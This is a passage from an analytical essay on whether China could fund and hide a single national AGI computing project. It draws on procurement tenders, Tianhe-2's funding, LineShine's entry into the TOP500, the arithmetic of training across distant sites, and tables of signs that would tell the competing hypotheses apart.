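The notice gives the make of the switches and cables but not of the AI chips. The contractor must also supply a spare server with eight chips, whose required memory and speed match those of Nvidia's B200, which American export controls restrict. If the other servers also have eight chips each, the cluster has 1,024. An analyst would count this cluster under Shenzhen by payer and under Guizhou by site, but could not classify it by user. The secrecy is probably commercial, since a landlord may not want competitors to know its tenants or where it got its chips. The same clause would conceal a national project just as well. In another Longgang notice, the buyer wants more AI servers and cites a city plan and the needs of prospective customers, who are also unnamed.

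Other tenders give more detail. In Guangxi Information Center's *Procurement of Intelligent Computing Services* (2026), the southern region of Guangxi budgets 72 million yuan for AI computing. Of this, 41.9 million is for at least 354 petaflops for the regional government's own cloud, so we know both the payer and the user. Deep News' *910 Million Yuan! SENSETIME-W (Yancheng) Smart Computing Center Project* (2025), an item on an investors' news feed, describes a data centre in the eastern city of Yancheng. The buyer is an obscure local company, but the project's name includes SenseTime, a well-known AI developer. An analyst who read hundreds of such notices might find one laboratory's name in several provinces, though buyers could easily leave the name out.

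The project may not need a conspicuously large building either. *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (Shenzhen Daily, 2020) reports that Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei installed what the newspaper called the world's largest AI computing platform in an industrial park that year. The platform took up 3,011 square metres, less than half a football pitch.

Military funding is the hardest to trace, because China publishes its total defence budget but very little about individual programmes. However, civilian budgets can also pay for a military institution's work, as they did with the supercomputer Tianhe-2.

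### Who paid for Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer in June 2013. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which answers to both the defence and education ministries, built it with the server maker Inspur. It then went to a new national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*, Guangdong province, the city of Guangzhou and the two universities, Sun Yat-sen and the National University of Defense Technology, founded the centre together with support from the science ministry.

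At the time, Tianhe-2 looked like a mayor's project. *Guangzhou to Spend 2.4 Billion RMB on the World's Fastest Computer* (Tan and Liu, 2012) reports that Mayor Chen Jianhua told a conference on city management that he would go to Changsha that weekend to order the machine. He said it would cost 2.4 billion yuan and become the city's "brain", and he put its speed at 11 exaflops, more than 300 times the speed it reached. *'Tian He II’ will be Located in the East Campus* (Shi, 2012) reports that the city government signed the development contract with the defence university two months later.

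Tianhe-2 was also a major project of the science ministry's 863 programme, which then funded much of China's high-technology research, according to a newspaper report that Sun Yat-sen University (2013) republished. Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, cites a specialist's presentation according to which local governments matched 863 money for Tianhe-2 and for another supercomputer planned in Chongqing. He also cites two budget figures that imply different limits on what the ministry could have paid. One is 1.2 billion yuan of 863 money for supercomputers between 2011 and 2015, with another 600 million for software. The other is a total of 4 billion yuan for supercomputing over the same years, 60 per cent from the ministry and 40 per cent from local governments.

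| Assumption about the 2.4 billion yuan | Science ministry | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| The city bought the machine, as the mayor's remarks imply | 0 | 2.4 billion (100%) |
| The ministry split its 1.2 billion evenly between Guangzhou and Chongqing | 0.6 billion (25%) | 1.8 billion (75%) |
| Local governments matched the ministry yuan for yuan | 1.2 billion (50%) | 1.2 billion (50%) |
| The national ratio of 60 to 40 applied | 1.44 billion (60%) | 0.96 billion (40%) |

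The ministry probably paid between 25 and 60 per cent of the cost. The top of that range would exceed what the 863 programme apparently had for supercomputers, so half or less seems likelier. We also don't know how the province and the city divided the local share. The price is uncertain too, since China Daily's *China bytes back with fastest computer* (2013) puts the project at $407.5 million, or about 2.5 billion yuan. We can't say who paid for what even though this was one of the most famous computers in the world and nobody was hiding it.

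Tianhe-2's users were more varied than its link to a defence university might suggest. By 2014 it had served 120 clients at 34 per cent of its capacity, according to South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*. Tsay expected some military work, and the 863 programme offered 10 million yuan for software to simulate nuclear fusion and fission and the same sum for software to render animated films. In 2015 the United States banned Intel from selling more processors for the machine. insideHPC's *An Open Invitation to Work on the Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2015) quotes Lu Yutong, a professor from the defence university, as insisting that "we are an open center". She conceded that the university's name could be a sensitive subject.

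Tianhe-2 had too many clients and too much idle capacity to be a single project in the sense used here, but its funding shows how such a project could be paid for. If the ministry had kept its part secret, the public record would have contained an ambitious mayor, a purchase and a plan for a smarter city, just as it would have if local competition had been the only cause.

### When China left the ranking

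The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by their speed on a standard mathematical test. Owners submit their machines voluntarily. An entry normally gives the site, chip type, number of processor cores and speed, but it has never included who paid for the machine or who uses it.

China stopped submitting its newest machines to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, though The Standard's *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* gives the date as 2023. By June 2025, the ranking listed 46 Chinese machines, down from 63 six months earlier, and none were new. Specialists believed China already had at least two exascale machines, which can do a quintillion calculations a second, so the lack of new entries didn't mean it had stopped building supercomputers.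 The two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known only because scientists described their work on them in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit.

Outsiders therefore lost the routine record of where a new machine was, when it started and how fast it ran. Their information then depended on which scientists published.

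In June 2026 LineShine, a computer at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list at number one with 2.198 exaflops, as reported in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It had first been switched on the previous December, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on such centres. Local documents and news reports had already pointed to the machine. Unlock's *China invests 3 billion yuan to build world's first exascale supercomputer* (2018) relayed a *China Daily* report on the centre's plan. In June 2023 the city issued a planning permit for 116,815 square metres of buildings for the centre's upgrade. Although China was keeping the machine off the international list, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Action Plan for Computing Infrastructure* (2024–2025) gave its approximate size by setting a target of 2 exaflops of supercomputing by 2025.

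It is still unclear who funded LineShine. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that it was developed without public money. That is hard to reconcile with the planning permit, which lists the city's science commission as the land user and a type of land contract used for plots that the state allocates without an auction. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *List of Major Projects for 2026* lists the city's science bureau and a development company as responsible for the upgrade. The public sector therefore seems to have provided the land and probably the buildings, but someone else may have bought the computer. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes the machine down to the number of cores in a processor, but not who made the processor or who paid.

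Dongarra's report also shows how counting users over a short period can mislead. One team simulated a human-sized brain on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, or 81 per cent of the machine. Another used 20,480 nodes, or 90 per cent, to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in less than a day. Counting users on either day would have given an effective number close to 1, though over a year it could be in the dozens. The computer also ran climate and earthquake simulations, so the brain simulation need not have been part of an AGI effort, despite China's interest in brain science. A reservation lasting months would be much better evidence of a single project than a very large job that finishes within a day.

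China's return to the ranking is weak evidence about AI. LineShine can do about 11 exaflops at the lower precision common in AI work, which is about 0.4 per cent of the national total for AI computing in September 2026, if the figures are comparable. The Standard quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, as saying that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. Those companies mostly don't submit them, in America or in China. The top ten were unchanged in November, according to TOP500 (2026), so no other Chinese machine had joined LineShine there.

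### Can one laboratory train across many sites?

A project paid for through many budgets would probably also be spread across many sites. Whether that is a handicap depends on how much the sites have to send one another.

In the simplest method, each site has a complete copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, every site has calculated how it would adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learns. The sites must average their adjustments before they go on. For N parameters at b bytes each, on a line that carries B bits a second, sending them takes

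t = 8bN/B

With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would involve sending 16 trillion bits. The Longgang company wanted a private line of 200 gigabits a second between two points in Gui'an, which would take 80 seconds to carry that much data. If the computing for each step took 20 seconds, the chips would spend four fifths of their time waiting.

The sites can avoid most of this waiting by exchanging less often. If each does H steps of T seconds on its own before they average, the share of time spent computing is

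HT / (HT + t)

With the same line and the same 20-second steps, the chips spend 20 per cent of their time computing if the copies of the model exchange updates after every step, 71 per cent if they exchange after every ten and 99 per cent if they exchange after every 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each step may improve the model less even though the chips are busier.

Distance adds little time to an 80-second exchange, because light travels through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds. Delay becomes a serious problem when engineers split a single copy of the model between sites, because chips at one site then have to wait for results from the other. If the model had 100 layers and needed four exchanges for each, a single pass would lose 4 seconds to delay alone. A sensible project would therefore keep each copy at one site.

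That sets a low minimum size for a useful site. During training, each copy of a model usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters, before temporary working data. If all its servers matched the spare, the Longgang cluster would have about 179 terabytes on its chips, easily enough to hold the model. But a laboratory would need dozens of such clusters to train it quickly, and every extra copy makes the drift harder to manage.

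Companies have already done some of this. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in several data centres at once, on its own fast network. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of machines exchanged updates only every 500 steps and trained models about as well as machines in constant contact. Those models had at most 400 million parameters. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents, a hundredth of the size in the example above.

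In 2025 it refined a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This method suits scattered sites because distant machines can spend most of their time producing answers. They occasionally receive an updated model and send back text, which is much smaller than the model.

Liu Yunjie cites Chinese tests with 98 per cent efficiency over 2,000 kilometres, which is plausible on this arithmetic. A trillion-parameter model could reach that figure on a 200-gigabit line if the sites exchanged data about every 200 steps. Exchanging data after every step would require about 39 terabits a second. Engineers can lower both requirements by compressing the data or sending it while the chips are working. Training the largest models across distant, ordinary data centres is thus probably possible, but nobody has shown publicly how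 much quality would be lost.

For this reason, a large number of sites is only weak evidence against a single project, and the lack of one enormous site isn't much stronger. Analysts would learn more by counting groups of sites that could work together. These sites would need high-capacity lines between them and the same advanced chips, since efficiency drops sharply across different makes. Ten medium-sized centres that met both conditions would deserve more attention than one huge centre in Ningxia with mixed hardware. Ordering the lines also creates another set of tenders for analysts to read.

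### Signs that would separate the hypotheses

The signs below would show a single project even if its money came from many budgets, because each involves a province, company or laboratory giving up something it would normally keep. Matching provincial plans and shared slogans can't show this, because provinces also produce them by copying.

| Sign | Single project | Managed portfolio | Diffuse subsidy | Commercial race |
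|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips reserved for one user | Expected | Shares for several users | Unlikely | Only if one company outbids the rest |
| Provinces pay for facilities elsewhere without local return | Expected | Possible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Rival laboratories merged or denied chips | Expected when chips are short | Weak ones dropped, several kept | Unlikely | Takeovers, but no orders |
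| One programme protected while other parks are cut | Expected | Several protected | Each province protects its own | Parks with customers survive |
| A few training users fill most advanced capacity | Expected, all under one command | Several rivals | Unlikely | Quite likely |
| One authority can move staff and budgets | True by definition | Some budgets, rarely staff | No | No |

The same signs would appear in different records, and none is beyond an innocent explanation.

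| Sign | Where it would appear | Innocent explanation | Reported by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips reserved for one user | Chip deliveries, suppliers' filings, tenders without competition | A customer paid early for a large order | No. Several internet companies are reported to be buying up advanced chips |
| Provinces pay for facilities elsewhere without local return | Provincial budgets, bond prospectuses, fund accounts | Cheaper power, with local firms using the machines remotely | Only half of it. Longgang's cluster is in Guizhou, but the company that built it collects rent |
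| Rival laboratories merged or denied chips | Company registers, stock-exchange filings, chip deliveries | A failed business, a takeover or a general shortage | No. New developers are still entering, and the H200 restrictions weren't aimed at one laboratory's rivals |
| One programme protected while other parks are cut | Bond quotas, project approvals, cancelled tenders | The protected programme has customers | No. The known limits depend on how much a city uses its data centres |
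| A few training users fill most advanced capacity | Cloud companies' filings, operators' usage records, leaks | Large companies have the most work to run | Partly. Nobody has published the users' shares |
| One authority can move staff and budgets | Appointment notices, budget transfers, laboratory staff lists | A joint appointment or an ordinary promotion | Not for AGI. Reuters described something similar for the secret lithography machine |

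The provincial payments would be especially hard to explain as ordinary provincial spending. A provincial leader has little reason to pay for somebody else's laboratory year after year, with no shares, rent, jobs or credit, unless a higher authority requires it or promises something in return. By contrast, the leader may well pay for a data centre in Guizhou if companies at home use it, or buy a stake in a Beijing laboratory that might open a local office.

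Bond prospectuses are a good place to look for signs of a single project, because local governments that sell special-purpose bonds have to tell investors where the money for repayment will come from. If one laboratory used a data centre free of charge, the prospectus could not list rent from that laboratory as a source of repayment. Officials could fill the gap by having a state telecom company rent the whole centre, and the analyst would then need to find out whether the telecom company had a paying tenant of its own.

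The concentration of training among a few companies is much weaker evidence of a single national project. Although it most closely matches the scenario in *AI 2027*, a commercial race could produce it too. It would begin to distinguish a national project from a commercial race only if those companies were sharing engineers, or if one of them kept its computing capacity after another had offered to pay more for it.

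Authority over staff is the sign closest to the definition of a single project, but it also needs careful interpretation. Lu Yutong, the professor who defended Tianhe-2's openness in 2015, was LineShine's chief designer and directs the national supercomputing centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). She can presumably coordinate the two centres' work, but China has few people with her experience, and both cities might want her without anyone in Beijing planning it. It would be much stronger evidence if someone transferred engineers out of a private laboratory against its wishes.

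### What a government could hide, and what it would cost

The government can easily hide who is paying by using channels that already exist, such as matching funds and telecom companies' capital spending. Using more budgets means more officials know something about the project, but each may know only that a higher office wants a data centre. Hiding who uses the data centre is nearly as easy as long as the user is a tenant, as Longgang's confidentiality clause shows.

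Sites are harder to hide. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts at full speed, and its buildings needed land and a permit. A government could keep the land and permit records offline, move the work to military land, or spread the machines among ordinary parks at some loss of efficiency. But staff, suppliers and power companies would still know that somebody was using a lot of equipment, just as neighbours and workers noticed the Manhattan Project when Congress had not.

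Reserving chips for a large project would be hard to hide. High-end chips are scarce, so giving many of them to one laboratory would leave at least some of its rivals short. At least ten companies in China are developing large models, and their investors expect explanations. Companies listed in Hong Kong, such as Zhipu, must also disclose important changes in their business. Officials could compensate the companies that went short with money or imported chips, but that would raise the cost and create more records. A small secret project could avoid the problem by using few chips, but it would then be unlikely to overtake laboratories that had many.

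Secrecy would also deny officials the credit that usually encourages them to spend. Guangzhou's mayor announced the price of Tianhe-2 before he went to order it. A leader who had to finance a secret laboratory in another province could not show the public or most colleagues what the money had bought, so Beijing would have to reward him in some other way. Scientists want recognition too. The papers that revealed OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were entries for a prize, and a ban on publishing would make it harder to recruit ambitious people. Addison Snell, who heads a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted LineShine and wanted recognition for it.

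Beijing could avoid most of these drawbacks by waiting. It might have the authority to take over a laboratory's chips but see no reason to use it yet. Until it did, companies would keep competing, provinces would keep copying each other, and none of the signs in the table would appear, except perhaps in an unpublished document. Whether this would already count as a single project is partly a matter of definition, but the spending would look the same as if Beijing had no such plan.

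### Why missing records prove little

Suppose that a single project would have a 20 per cent chance of leaving each of the six signs in public records by now, and that the other three arrangements would each have a 5 per cent chance. The absence of one sign then has a likelihood ratio of 80/95, or 0.84. If the six signs were independent, the absence of all of them would have a ratio of 0.36 and would reduce a starting probability of 5 per cent to 1.8 per cent. But a government that hides its chip deliveries well probably hides its budget transfers well too. In the extreme case, where either all six signs become public or none do, the six failed searches count as only one, and the probability falls only to 4.2 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on the government deciding to hide the signs together, which seems realistic.

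A missing record is also stronger evidence in some sources than in others. OceanLight's absence from the TOP500 was nearly useless as evidence because submission was voluntary and China had stopped taking part. Tender notices are only slightly better, since a buyer can omit the user's name or ask a private company to make the purchase. By contrast, if the shareholder register and stock-exchange filings show no sign of a merger between Zhipu and a rival, there probably hasn't been one, because the companies would have to report it. Zhipu could still be sharing its engineers and machines under an informal order, which neither record would show.
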